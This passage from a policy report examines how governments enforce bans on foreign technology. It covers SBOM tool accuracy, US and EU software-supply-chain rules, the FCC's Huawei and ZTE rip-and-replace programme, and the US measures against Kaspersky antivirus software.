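The remaining 360 products are harder to judge. For the 260 that have an SBOM but no match, the agency can rule out Log4j only if the list is complete. CISA wants SBOM authors to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld, which would let the agency identify the incomplete lists. For the 100 products without an SBOM, the search provides no information. It therefore shows that at least 40 of the 400 products contain Log4j, not that exactly 40 do.

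### How far SBOM tools agree

How complete a list is depends a good deal on the tool that made it. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 projects in the programming language JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust. They generated a fresh lockfile for each project and treated it as the true list of its packages. On Rust, the tools listed between 84 and 100 per cent of the packages on average. On JavaScript, cdxgen listed about 99 per cent, Syft 44 per cent and Trivy 33 per cent.

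Much of the JavaScript gap exists because Syft and Trivy, by design, often leave out development dependencies, which programmers use for building and testing and which normally don't ship with the product. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. That may be fine for a ban on what runs on government computers, but it would be a serious gap for a government that worries about foreign code in the tools that build its software.

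Other differences were mistakes. Trivy omitted one development package but listed another that only the omitted package needed. The tool cdxgen listed a component called "for@license" because it misread a comment in the code, and it skipped any folder named "examples". When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless recipient could take to mean that the product was clean.

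Bhuiyan and colleagues generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, using GitHub's own generator and three other tools. For 600 projects, they also identified the actual components and checked the tools against them. The table gives the average percentage of a project's actual components that each tool listed.

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
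| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4 | 98.4 | 80.3 |
| GitHub | 57.3 | 38.2 | 86.7 |
| Trivy | 32.3 | 54.9 | 26.5 |
| Syft | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.0 |

For Java projects, GitHub's export feature missed more than 60 per cent of components on average, while Microsoft's free tool found nearly all of them. The tools also listed components that were not there. For Python projects, fewer than half of the components listed by even the best tool matched real ones.

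Government offices often run older software, and some of it probably has components that are harder to list than those of popular open-source projects. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that SBOM tools rely on package managers' records, so their lists may be incomplete where developers don't use a package manager much. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 container images (bundles of software ready to run) from the public store Docker Hub. In 51 per cent of them, someone had installed at least one package by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed 30 to 70 per cent of those installations.

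CISA is more hopeful. Its guidance drops its 2021 request that recipients tolerate mistakes, reasoning that they "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The study by Bhuiyan and colleagues, published the same month, doesn't support that expectation for lists that developers make with a default tool. A supplier that carefully records its own build could produce a much more accurate list, but a recipient can't easily tell which kind it has received.

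### Whether recipients use SBOMs

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to organisations that were already using SBOMs when Log4Shell appeared, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automation for reading the lists. SBOMs were also still new. The Linux Foundation's *State of Software Bill of Materials*, an early survey, found that 47 per cent of organisations were using them, and that three quarters of those both produced and consumed them. It forecast that 78 per cent would use them in 2022.

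*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (ENISA, 2026) also reports a figure of 78 per cent, in this case for respondents whose organisations have started to adopt SBOMs. But 44 per cent of respondents were still in a pilot or limited phase, and only 9 per cent had a mature, automated process. The two surveys had different respondents, and organisations that answer questions about SBOMs are probably keener on them than most. ENISA also found that 28 per cent used a proprietary format or no standard format, which makes a list harder for a customer's software to read.

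*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), an interview study, found that few software organisations produced SBOMs and that consuming them was "not yet happening". Some interviewees may have seen SBOM work as a formality.

The software for reading the lists is also unreliable. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), describes a large comparison in which one SBOM scanner reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and another 43,553. A search for a banned component should give more consistent results, because it only has to match an identifier, not judge which flaws apply. It also needs less daily attention, since an agency could file its SBOMs for years and search them once, on the day an order arrives, if it had kept them current and could still open them.

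### What the law requires

American rules on SBOMs began with President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. It followed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The order directed officials to write purchasing guidance that covered giving buyers an SBOM. In July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published an SBOM's minimum contents, which were seven fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the list's author and the time of its creation.

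The 2021 minimum required suppliers to list only top-level dependencies. By Google's original count, such a list would have shown Log4j in about one in five of the affected packages. CISA's 2026 revision calls for all indirect dependencies as well, but it "does not create new requirements", so suppliers must follow it only where a law or contract requires it.

In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-22-18, which told agencies how to carry out the executive order. Agencies had to collect a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices, but did not have to verify it. CISA later wrote a standard form for these statements. An agency could also ask for an SBOM if the software was important enough, but the memo, which was the strictest government-wide rule, did not require one.

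On 23 January 2026, OMB's director rescinded that memo and a companion, M-23-16, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it neglected insecure hardware. His memo, M-26-05, still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form and may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, he told agencies that require SBOMs to ask for one that covers the running system.

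The rescission ended agencies' duty to collect the same statement from every supplier, but SBOMs were optional for agencies before and still are. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the practical effect as a move to decentralised, agency-specific requirements. Two agencies can now hold very different information about the same product, which can complicate a removal order that covers both. Requirements for a single programme can also go well beyond the old rules. Contractors that want work on Golden Dome, the US missile-defence project, will need bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

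The rule for medical devices is stricter. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a company that applies to sell a device with software and an internet connection to include an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an application without one. This gives the FDA leverage that OMB never had, since the company cannot sell the device without the FDA's permission. The rule does not cover devices already in hospitals unless their makers submit a new application.

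The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act reaches much further, because it covers most hardware and software products with a digital connection that companies sell in the EU, whoever the buyer is. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The act's main obligations, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must keep the SBOM in a common machine-readable format as part of their technical documentation. National market surveillance authorities can ask to see it, but customers have no general right to a copy. For most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

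The EU act requires an SBOM to cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply and still leave out a banned package two levels down. Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's choice of SBOM tool could also put it out of compliance without its knowledge. But the act gives European governments a legal way to obtain the SBOM of a product they did not buy, which American agencies mostly lack. If an EU country banned a component, its authority could at least ask manufacturers for their SBOMs, although the act is meant to improve security and does not address a component's nationality.

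### Whether an SBOM makes a ban enforceable

An SBOM helps most when a ban names a particular package, the package has a public identifier and the supplier is honest. It can also put pressure on a less honest supplier. Section 889 requires only a reasonable inquiry from a contractor, but a supplier that signs an SBOM has made a specific statement about the contents of one product. The buyer can scan the product, compare the results with the SBOM and ask the supplier to explain any component it left out.

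But most of the bans described so far name companies and their affiliates, or a country, rather than packages. None of CISA's 17 fields records ownership or nationality. The nearest, "component producer", holds a single name, and a buyer who saw "Lorex" there would not have learned about Dahua. Often even the name is missing. In the test by Prado and colleagues, none of the three tools filled in the supplier for any component. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that no GitHub SBOM met the 2021 minimum, also because the supplier was missing.

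Somebody therefore has to match package names to their owners and update the matches as projects change hands. A government office could do that once for everyone, much as officials would for chipmakers under the proposed chip rule.

The producer field also does little to identify who wrote the code. An open-source package may have hundreds of contributors in dozens of countries, but the SBOM lists only the project or organisation that maintains it. Code that a developer copied by hand may not appear at all. CISA suggests listing it as if it were a separate package, which works only if the developer remembers to do so.

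A search can also miss a component that is listed under another name. In one JavaScript project that Prado and colleagues examined, the label "react-dom" pointed to a different package, "@hot-loader/react-dom". Two of the tools reported the label and only one reported the real name, so a search for the real name would have missed the package in two of the three SBOMs.

Services that a program calls over a network are a larger gap. The tools build their lists mainly from package files, and a product that sends text to a hosted AI model may contain only a small client library and the service's address. DeepSeek's service accepts requests from OpenAI's client library, so the SBOM of a product that relies on DeepSeek could list a package from OpenAI and no Chinese component. CISA acknowledges that SBOMs for cloud software and AI may need more fields, and in May 2026 it issued separate guidance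 on SBOMs for AI with its G7 partners.

The supplier usually writes the SBOM. The digital signature that CISA now recommends shows who issued an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed list can still be wrong. CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness outside its guidance and suggests that recipients use tools such as binary analysis to look for unlisted components. An agency that follows this advice needs a copy of the product, which it won't have for a cloud service. Its scan will also have the same trouble with hand-installed and compiled code as anyone else's.

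SBOMs could still help to find a useful number of installations. In the hypothetical ministry's case, the rule covered 900 systems and owners had found the component in 630. If suppliers sent SBOMs for 60 per cent of systems and those lists showed the component 80 per cent of the time, the ministry would find about 130 of the 270 installations that owners had missed. The share found would rise from 0.70 to 0.84, and the share of all systems free of the component from 0.48 to about 0.58. This assumes that suppliers' lists are as good for the systems that owners overlooked as for the rest. A company that sells a banned product under another name is likely to send no SBOM, or one that repeats the false name, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

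## Removing hardware: Huawei and ZTE network equipment

A phone company usually knows where its Huawei equipment is, because it bought the radios, installed them on its towers and runs them from its own control room. Removing the equipment without interrupting service is much harder than finding it. The United States has paid small carriers to do this since 2022, under a programme called "rip and replace". By June 2026 the carriers had finished 42 per cent of the projects.

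### Why the parts come from one maker

Each tower site has antennas, radio units, and a baseband unit. The radio units convert data to radio waves and back. The baseband unit is a computer that schedules when each phone transmits and corrects errors in the signal. The sites connect to the core, a small number of facilities that verify subscribers' identities and route their calls and data. Engineers use management software to configure and update all the sites from one place.

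An industry body called 3GPP sets standards for the links between phone and tower and between tower and core. As a result, any modern phone works on most networks, and an operator can buy its core from one company and its tower equipment from another. The link between the radio unit and the baseband unit is less standardized. Most makers follow a common specification, CPRI, but it leaves so many details to each maker that a Huawei radio normally won't work with an Ericsson baseband unit. Each maker also writes its own management software. An operator that wants to remove one Huawei part from a site therefore usually has to replace the rest. An open version of the link between radio and baseband exists, but most networks now in service were built before it or don't use it.

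Neighbouring towers also coordinate to hand over moving phones and limit interference, and they tend to do this best when all their equipment comes from one company. So operators generally replace equipment a whole district at a time. In most early 5G networks, a phone first connects to a 4G site, which then adds the 5G link, and operators mostly bought both layers from the same maker. A ban on 5G equipment can therefore force operators to remove 4G equipment that the ban doesn't cover.

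### What replacement involves

The best public descriptions of the work come from carriers asking for more time. The FCC's May 2026 order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, quotes 27 of them. Before anyone climbs a tower, the carrier has to check that the tower can bear the new equipment, get permission from the landowner and sometimes from several public agencies, and order the parts. Viaero Wireless, a regional carrier based in Colorado, said that every piece has to be at a site before a crew can start, so a few late parts can hold up several sites.

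After the crew has finished, engineers drive around the area measuring the signal, adjust the site and neighbouring ones, and check that emergency calls get through. Pine Telephone expected this to take ten weeks after it installed a new core router. But its supplier had specified a router that didn't work with Pine's network, which delayed the company by several months.

Some of the equipment is in customers' homes. Point Broadband had to replace Huawei devices on 1,500 customers' premises before it could remove the Huawei routers at its own sites. Hotwire, which serves tens of thousands of homes, could not get into some of them even after sending emails and texts and knocking on doors. Plateau Telecommunications needed 3,000 new customer devices, but its supplier stopped making them.

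Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft from towers on the ground, has to switch the whole country over at once because its old and new networks cannot run at the same time. Before the switch, it needs flight tests, approval from the aviation regulator and new software on its customers' aircraft. In April 2026 none of those steps could begin, because Gogo's supplier was many months late with the final software.

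### The American programme and its money

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 directed the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. Carriers then asked for about $5.6 billion in more than 181 applications, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Chairwoman Rosenworcel Notifies Congress of Demand for Rip and Replace Program*. In July 2022 the FCC accepted $4.98 billion of that as eligible, according to Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds*.

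The law required the FCC to divide the money equitably if there was not enough. The FCC gave each carrier in its first priority group, those with no more than two million customers, about 39.5 per cent of its approved costs. The carriers still had to remove all the equipment within one year of their first payment.

In October 2023 the FCC gave several carriers another six months to remove their equipment because the programme was short of money, according to Fierce Network. By May 2024, nearly 40 per cent of the companies in the programme needed more government money to finish the work, according to Shepardson, in *More funds needed for US telecoms to remove Chinese equipment, says FCC*. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury in December 2024. The FCC raised the first group's allocations to 100 per cent in April 2025 and began paying out the new money on 8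 May, which gave the carriers a new deadline of 8 May 2026. A sale of radio spectrum licences in June 2026 raised $3.572 billion in winning bids, and the FCC repaid the loan that September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

The first group has 126 projects, each of which is one application, so a company can have several. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025), from December 2025, lists 13 of them (10 per cent) as certified complete by carriers. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the number at 53 (42 per cent) in mid-June 2026. The share of projects actually finished probably doubled rather than quadrupled, because the FCC estimated in December that carriers had finished 21 per cent but had not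 yet filed certificates for some of them.

The 126 projects were expected to cost about $38 million each on average, though the final bills may differ. This estimate assumes that $1.9 billion covered 39.5 per cent of the first group's costs, which puts those costs at about $4.8 billion. Dividing $4.98 billion by 126 gives a slightly higher average of $39.5 million, because that total seems to include costs from Level 3 Communications, a larger carrier outside the first group. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for only $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the $4.98 billion. The small projects may have finished first, the bills may be late, or the work may have cost less than the carriers forecast.

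That $1.49 billion is also less than Congress first provided. The programme was short of money for almost three years but never came close to spending what it had, because of how the FCC had to divide it. A carrier given 39.5 per cent of its costs would have had to sign contracts for a whole network without knowing who would pay for the rest. In 2022, $1.9 billion would have paid in full for 50 average projects at $38 million each. The government could have started with the 50 whose equipment worried it most, but the other carriers would have had to wait without funding, and their representatives in Congress would presumably have objected.

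### Extensions and the next count

On 1 May 2026, a week before the deadline, the FCC gave extensions to 27 carriers, covering 65 of the 126 projects. Most got until 8 November. The FCC gave extensions to four more carriers in June (*Streamlined Resolution of Requests*, 2026), and a further notice in September gave second extensions to four carriers. NfinityLink, a small carrier that had received defective power equipment and suffered a ransomware attack, now has until 8 March 2027. Level 3 has until 27 May 2027, but the FCC had money for only about 30 per cent of Level 3's costs.

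The FCC has to report to Congress every 180 days, so the next report should appear around 12 December 2026. It will be the first to cover the November deadline.

The 42 per cent also understates how much equipment is gone. A project counts as complete only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, replaced it and disposed of it. Of the 27 carriers that got extensions in May, five told the FCC that they had already removed all their Huawei or ZTE equipment, and a sixth, Pine Belt Cellular, no longer ran any. Advantage Cellular was waiting for its last three pieces of new equipment. Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had finished removal and disposal at 41 of its 42 sites. All eight carriers' projects still counted as unfinished. Removing the equipment does more to reduce the danger that led to the ban than certifying a project as complete, but the FCC's headline figure doesn't count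 removals separately.

### Money, parts, labour, permits and weather

Lack of money was the main cause of delay until the spring of 2025 and then almost vanished from the record. By December 2025 no carrier cited it as an obstacle, according to the FCC. The delays since then have other causes. The FCC picked out the strongest reason each carrier gave for its May extension:

| Main reason | Carriers | Projects |
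|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty parts, software and services | 13 | 36 |
| Permits, leases and zoning | 7 | 16 |
| Weather and remoteness | 3 | 3 |
| No access to customers' premises | 2 | 8 |
| FCC hold on payments | 2 | 2 |

Labour does not appear in the table because the FCC recorded only one reason for each carrier, and nearly all carriers gave several. Viaero, which accounts for 22 of the 36 projects in the first row, complained of late antennas and power equipment but also called the lack of qualified workers "a primary source of delay". Large carriers and companies building broadband networks with federal money wanted the same tower crews. Country Wireless lost the crew due to work on its last five towers in northern Wisconsin, where the tower owner admits only crews it has certified.

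Permits delayed the carriers that work on public and tribal land. Union Telephone had 115 sites on such land. A permit from a federal or tribal agency typically took 15 months and in one case 51, and some permits allowed work for only three months a year. Pine Belt could not remove equipment from one tower because a migratory bird had nested there. In Alaska, TelAlaska had to send its equipment by barge, and the barges run only from about May to September, so it could not have met a deadline in early May.

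In the carriers' quarterly updates, the share reporting problems with parts rose from 17 per cent in December 2025 to 35 per cent in June 2026. The share reporting labour problems rose from 9 to 15 per cent, and weather problems from 4 to 15 per cent. These shares would have risen even if the work had not become harder, because carriers stop filing once they certify that they have finished. The later figures cover only 80 updates, mostly from carriers with work left.

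The causes of delay also overlap. Viaero blamed demand from data centres for its shortage of power equipment, and WorldCell Solutions could not get servers because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips. If both companies had been fully funded in 2022, they would have ordered before much of that demand arrived, though they might have met other shortages, since chips were scarce then too. Late funding therefore probably caused some of the delay now listed under "parts".

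### What paying for removal buys

Unlike contractors under Section 889, carriers in the FCC programme have a reason to find their banned equipment. The programme reimburses them for replacing the equipment they list, and they must replace anything they leave out at their own expense. For the carriers that applied, reimbursement also solved most of the problem of finding the equipment.

Companies may also be tempted to claim too much, for instance by using public money to replace an old network with a much better one. To prevent this, the FCC publishes a catalogue of normal prices, and its reviewers compare the capabilities of the new equipment with those of the old. They had received 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026. Approved funding averaged about $26,000 per claim received, though some claims were still under review. The FCC considers less than 0.1 per cent of its payments improper.

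Inspection is stricter than under Section 889. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) says that an outside administrator visits every carrier at some point to check that it has destroyed the old equipment. The penalties so far have been small. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to fine Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors in. Utah Broadband admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The rule that a carrier in serious breach must repay everything it received is a much bigger threat, because the programme's average project is $38 million.

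In September 2026, the FCC decided that it would pay for paperwork carriers do after their deadline, but not for physical removal (*Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs*, 2026). A carrier that runs out of extensions has to remove the remaining equipment at its own expense, which gives it a strong reason to hurry but also a reason to ask for another extension.

The public indirectly bore the cost, because the spectrum buyers' money would otherwise have gone to the Treasury or to some other public purpose. There is a reasonable case for public funding. The carriers had bought legal equipment, often because it was cheap and they served thinly populated areas, and an order to remove it without funding could have closed towers in places with no other service.

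### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European governments have left the cost to the operators and given them longer.

| | What must go | Deadline | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All Huawei and ZTE equipment in the carriers' networks | 8 May 2026, with extensions into 2027 | The government |
| Britain | Huawei equipment in network cores, then in all of 5G | End of 2023 for cores, end of 2027 for 5G | Operators |
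| Germany | Huawei and ZTE parts in 5G cores, then critical management software | End of 2026, then end of 2029 | Operators |
| EU proposal of January 2026 | Key components from suppliers the EU lists as high-risk | 36 months after the list appears | Operators |

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of network cores and to cap its share of the rest of the network at 35 per cent. In May the United States used its export controls to restrict Huawei's supply of chips. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment once it was built with substitute chips, and in July the government ordered operators to remove all of the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and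 cost up to £2 billion.

The operators' evidence to a parliamentary committee that month shows why Britain settled on seven years. Howard Watson, BT's head of technology, said that removing Huawei's equipment within three years would cause blackouts for 2G and 4G customers as well as 5G ones. He asked for at least five years and preferably seven.

Cores were supposed to be quicker to replace, since there are few of them and an operator can buy one from a different maker. The government still had to move the core deadline from January to December 2023. BT missed the December deadline too, although it said that more than 99 per cent of its core traffic had moved to other equipment. The last part of the work was small and slow, as it was with the three missing pieces at Advantage Cellular.

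In July 2024 the German government made agreements with the country's three established mobile operators instead of issuing an order. Huawei's radio units and antennas can stay on the towers after 2029 as long as another company's software manages them. This approach assumes that the danger comes from whoever controls the equipment and can update it. The plan is far cheaper than the American one, but if judged by how much hardware is removed, it will look like a failure because most will remain. It is also technically awkward, since Huawei designed its radios to work with its own management software. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, estimated that Chinese suppliers had provided 59 per cent of Germany's 5G radio network in 2022, which largely explains the choice.

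The EU has recommended restrictions on risky suppliers since 2020, but only ten of its 27 members had imposed any by June 2023. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making exclusion mandatory for mobile networks. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. The EU would then assess the risk and draw up a list of suppliers, after which operators would have three years to remove those suppliers' equipment. That looks tight for operators with tens of millions of customers, since American carriers with at most two million needed more than a year even with full funding.

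These measures have not pushed Huawei out of the world market. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, estimated Huawei's share of worldwide telecoms equipment sales at about 30 per cent in both 2020 and 2024. Sales in China hold that figure up, so it is weak evidence about Huawei's position in Europe. But it shows that Huawei can keep developing equipment without British or American customers, and that countries without a ban can keep buying it.

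### Salt Typhoon and the danger test

In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into at least nine US telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, collected call records, reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps and targeted the phones of senior politicians.

The hackers did not need Huawei equipment. In August 2025, American security agencies and their foreign partners published a joint account of the group's methods, which lists known flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. The agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. Suppliers had already issued fixes, but some of the operators had not installed them. A White House official, Anne Neuberger, said that in one case a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000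 routers.

Critics of the ban can fairly ask whether $4.98 billion was well spent when the largest carriers had not made basic repairs. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers have a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but withdrew the ruling that November, saying that it was unlawful and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their security voluntarily.

Defenders of the ban reply that a supplier, unlike Salt Typhoon, does not have to break in, because it sends updates and its engineers may log in to fix faults. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Huawei update could carry an attack that no patch would stop. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Australian officials had traced a 2012 intrusion to a Huawei software update containing malicious code. Huawei denied it, and the evidence is not public.

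They also point out that AT&T and Verizon had bought almost nothing from Huawei for their networks, partly because of pressure from Washington. Hackers who got into those networks had to use flaws in Cisco's equipment because that was what they found there. That seems right, so Salt Typhoon is poor evidence of how dangerous Huawei equipment would have been. The attack did settle one part of the older argument by showing that the Chinese state would go after American phone networks.

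But the same facts limit what removal can achieve. An attacker who can get in through an unpatched router loses little when a rural carrier takes down its Huawei radios. British inspectors, who examined Huawei's code for years at a centre the company paid for, reported serious defects in 2019 but did not think the Chinese state had put them there. Banning one maker does not remove the danger from other makers' badly written code.

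The best argument for the American programme may depend on where the equipment was. CNN reported in 2022 that an FBI investigation had found that Huawei equipment on towers near missile bases in the Midwest could capture and disrupt military communications, including those of the command that controls nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether anyone had used it that way, and Huawei denied that its equipment could do this. Much of that equipment belonged to Viaero. The company's 22 projects have the same weight in the FCC's total as any other 22, and they are among the last to finish. Viaero's extension ran out on 8 November 2026, but in its request the company had promised only to have all the Huawei equipment off its towers by the end of the year.

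## Cutting off a software vendor: Kaspersky

Software that updates itself can be removed much faster than a Huawei radio, which takes a crew at the tower, if its maker cooperates. In September 2024 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky began deleting its program from Americans' home computers and installing another company's in its place. It planned to switch about a million customers in twelve days. By then the US government had been acting against Kaspersky for seven years, first with two measures that bound federal agencies and later with one that bound the company itself.

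### What antivirus software can do on a machine

An antivirus program has to inspect every file that enters a computer, including files designed to hide from it. It therefore runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read any file and stop any other program. It recognises many threats by comparing files with signatures, which are patterns typical of known malware. Criminals write new malware every day, so the maker keeps sending new signatures. The program may also send suspicious files back to the maker for study.

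According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Commerce Department's decision against Kaspersky, the Kaspersky Security Network could collect a user's location, account names, running applications and downloaded files. Kaspersky sets the criteria for what looks suspicious and can change them daily. In principle, the company could write a rule that picks out documents containing a certain word, and few people outside it would notice.

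Other makers' products have much the same access. American officials worried about Kaspersky's because of who might give the company orders.

### The allegations and the denials

Much of Kaspersky's development takes place in Russia, and its founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lives there. Russian law obliges companies to help the Federal Security Service, and Kaspersky did not dispute that the law applied to it. The U.S. Commerce Department concluded that the Russian government could use the company to read Americans' files, plant malware or withhold malware signatures from chosen customers. The company often learns of software flaws before others do and knows which customers' devices run the flawed software, so it could also give hackers a list of vulnerable devices without planting anything.

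Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data that identified nobody. Commerce answered that the company's leaders could change that policy at any time, and that Kaspersky's licence agreement mentioned device identifiers and location data. Kaspersky offered outside checks of its products in 2017 and again in 2024, but officials found them insufficient both times. An inspector can look for malicious code in an update but cannot stop the company from withholding one. After the 2024 decision, Kaspersky (2024) blamed the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns".

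Calling the threat from Kaspersky "theoretical" is partly fair. Fortune's *There's a Lot of Suspect Kaspersky Software on Federal Computers* (2017) reports that Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of cybersecurity, told Congress in November 2017 that the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach caused by Kaspersky software. The best-known incident involved Nghia Hoang Pho, who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) and had taken classified material home. Kaspersky's program on his home computer flagged an NSA hacking tool and uploaded the archive containing it, along with classified documents. In a blog post quoted by The Daily Beast, the company said this was routine scanning and that it had deleted the files and shared them with nobody. But Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, cited a New York Times report that Russian government hackers had used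 the software to search computers for the code names of American intelligence programmes.

Even by Kaspersky's account, its software sent American secrets to a Russian company while working as designed. Whether that justifies a ban depends on the standard of proof. The public evidence was weak if a government must show that a supplier misused its access. If the risk that a foreign state could force the supplier to misuse it is enough, the government only had to show how the software worked and what Russian law said, and Kaspersky disputed little of either.

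### The 2017 directive

On 13 September 2017 DHS issued *BOD 17-01*, which ordered civilian agencies to remove "Kaspersky-branded products". Agencies had 30 days to search their systems and report how many machines had the software, and 60 days to submit a removal plan with costs and any replacements. At 90 days they had to start carrying out the plan, and then report every 30 days until they finished. The directive set no deadline for finishing.

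By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported. About 15 per cent of those, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky software, according to Manfra's testimony in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018). The six that had not reported were very small, some with only six to ten people, and needed help with the search. Most copies seem to have come bundled with other purchases. NASA had no record of buying the software separately, but had found it preinstalled on a small number of machines between 2013 and August 2017.

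DHS could check these reports with network sensors, which looked for federal computers contacting Kaspersky's internet addresses, as Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) describes. An antivirus program has to contact its maker to stay useful, so sensors can detect a copy that works normally. This kind of check is rarely possible with cameras.

Pisani and Nakashima (2017) reported in *Confusion hits consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky* that Best Buy and Office Depot would stop selling Kaspersky software, although the directive banning it applied only to federal agencies.

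DHS later said that by 9 April 2018, just under seven months after the directive, every agency had either found nothing or acted to remove what it had found. That was quick, but the directive did not cover the hardest part, which was Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. It did cover contractors' systems, but agencies decided which contractors to include, and Manfra was not sure that all the smaller ones had checked.

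### Code inside other companies' products

Congress tried to close that gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, enacted in December 2017. From 1 October 2018, section 1634 of the act barred the government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part".

Those words covered far more than the directive because antivirus companies also license their scanning engines, the part of the program that examines files. A firewall maker can license an engine and sell the firewall under its own name. In May 2018 The Daily Beast reported that officials were finding Kaspersky code in routers and firewalls and did not know how to remove all of it. Kaspersky's website listed technology partners that included D-Link, Check Point, Juniper and Allied Telesis, a major government supplier. A listing did not prove that any particular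 federal device contained the code, and the company would not say whether the list was complete. Around the time the article appeared, Kaspersky was sending American visitors to a version of the page without the list.

Suppliers were little help at first. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that many third-party providers "weren't even aware they had Kaspersky on their systems". Representative Ed Royce had introduced a bill in 2014 that would have made contractors disclose every binary component in their products, much as a software bill of materials does, but Congress never passed it. The 2018 act also provided no money for replacements. An agency that found Kaspersky code in a firewall had to buy another firewall out of its existing budget, which gave it little reason to look hard.

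The broader wording brought a larger share of installations under the rule, but people probably found a smaller share of those it covered. In August 2019, *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* (Brewster, 2019) reported that Expanse, a company that monitors internet traffic, had detected Kaspersky software on two military networks, eight civilian government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors. DHS maintained that agencies had removed the software, including from third-party technology.

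Expanse inferred the software's presence from traffic between those networks and Kaspersky's servers. Some of that traffic may have come from programs employees had brought in themselves, but Expanse's researchers thought most of the problem was Kaspersky code inside products the government had bought. An agency could easily miss that code if it searched only for the Kaspersky name.

Some manufacturers stopped supplying Kaspersky code themselves. Juniper told The Daily Beast that it no longer provided the code in its active products, and that customers had to switch it on themselves in older ones. Such a decision covers every later sale, while agencies would have to find the code one device at a time. In September 2019 the government made the ban permanent for civilian and military agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kaspersky permanently banned from providing services to the US government*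 (2019). Kaspersky had sued over the measures and lost on appeal.

### Ending the updates

Neither measure stopped private companies or households from using Kaspersky. In 2024 the security-ratings company Bitsight saw signs of Kaspersky products at nearly a quarter of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, according to ITPro's *What does the Kaspersky ban mean for businesses?*.

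The Justice Department referred the matter to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022, sent it an initial determination in October 2023 and received its written reply in January 2024. On 20 June 2024 Commerce announced its decision, the first final determination under its power over information and communications technology transactions. The case took almost three years, which is slow for a danger that officials considered serious, but the procedure let Kaspersky answer the evidence and propose safeguards.

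The decision barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans for antivirus or cybersecurity products from 20 July 2024. On 29 September it had to stop sending signatures and program updates and stop operating its Security Network on American machines. Reselling the software, licensing it for resale and building it into other products became illegal the same day. Commerce exempted threat intelligence, training and advisory services that only supply information.

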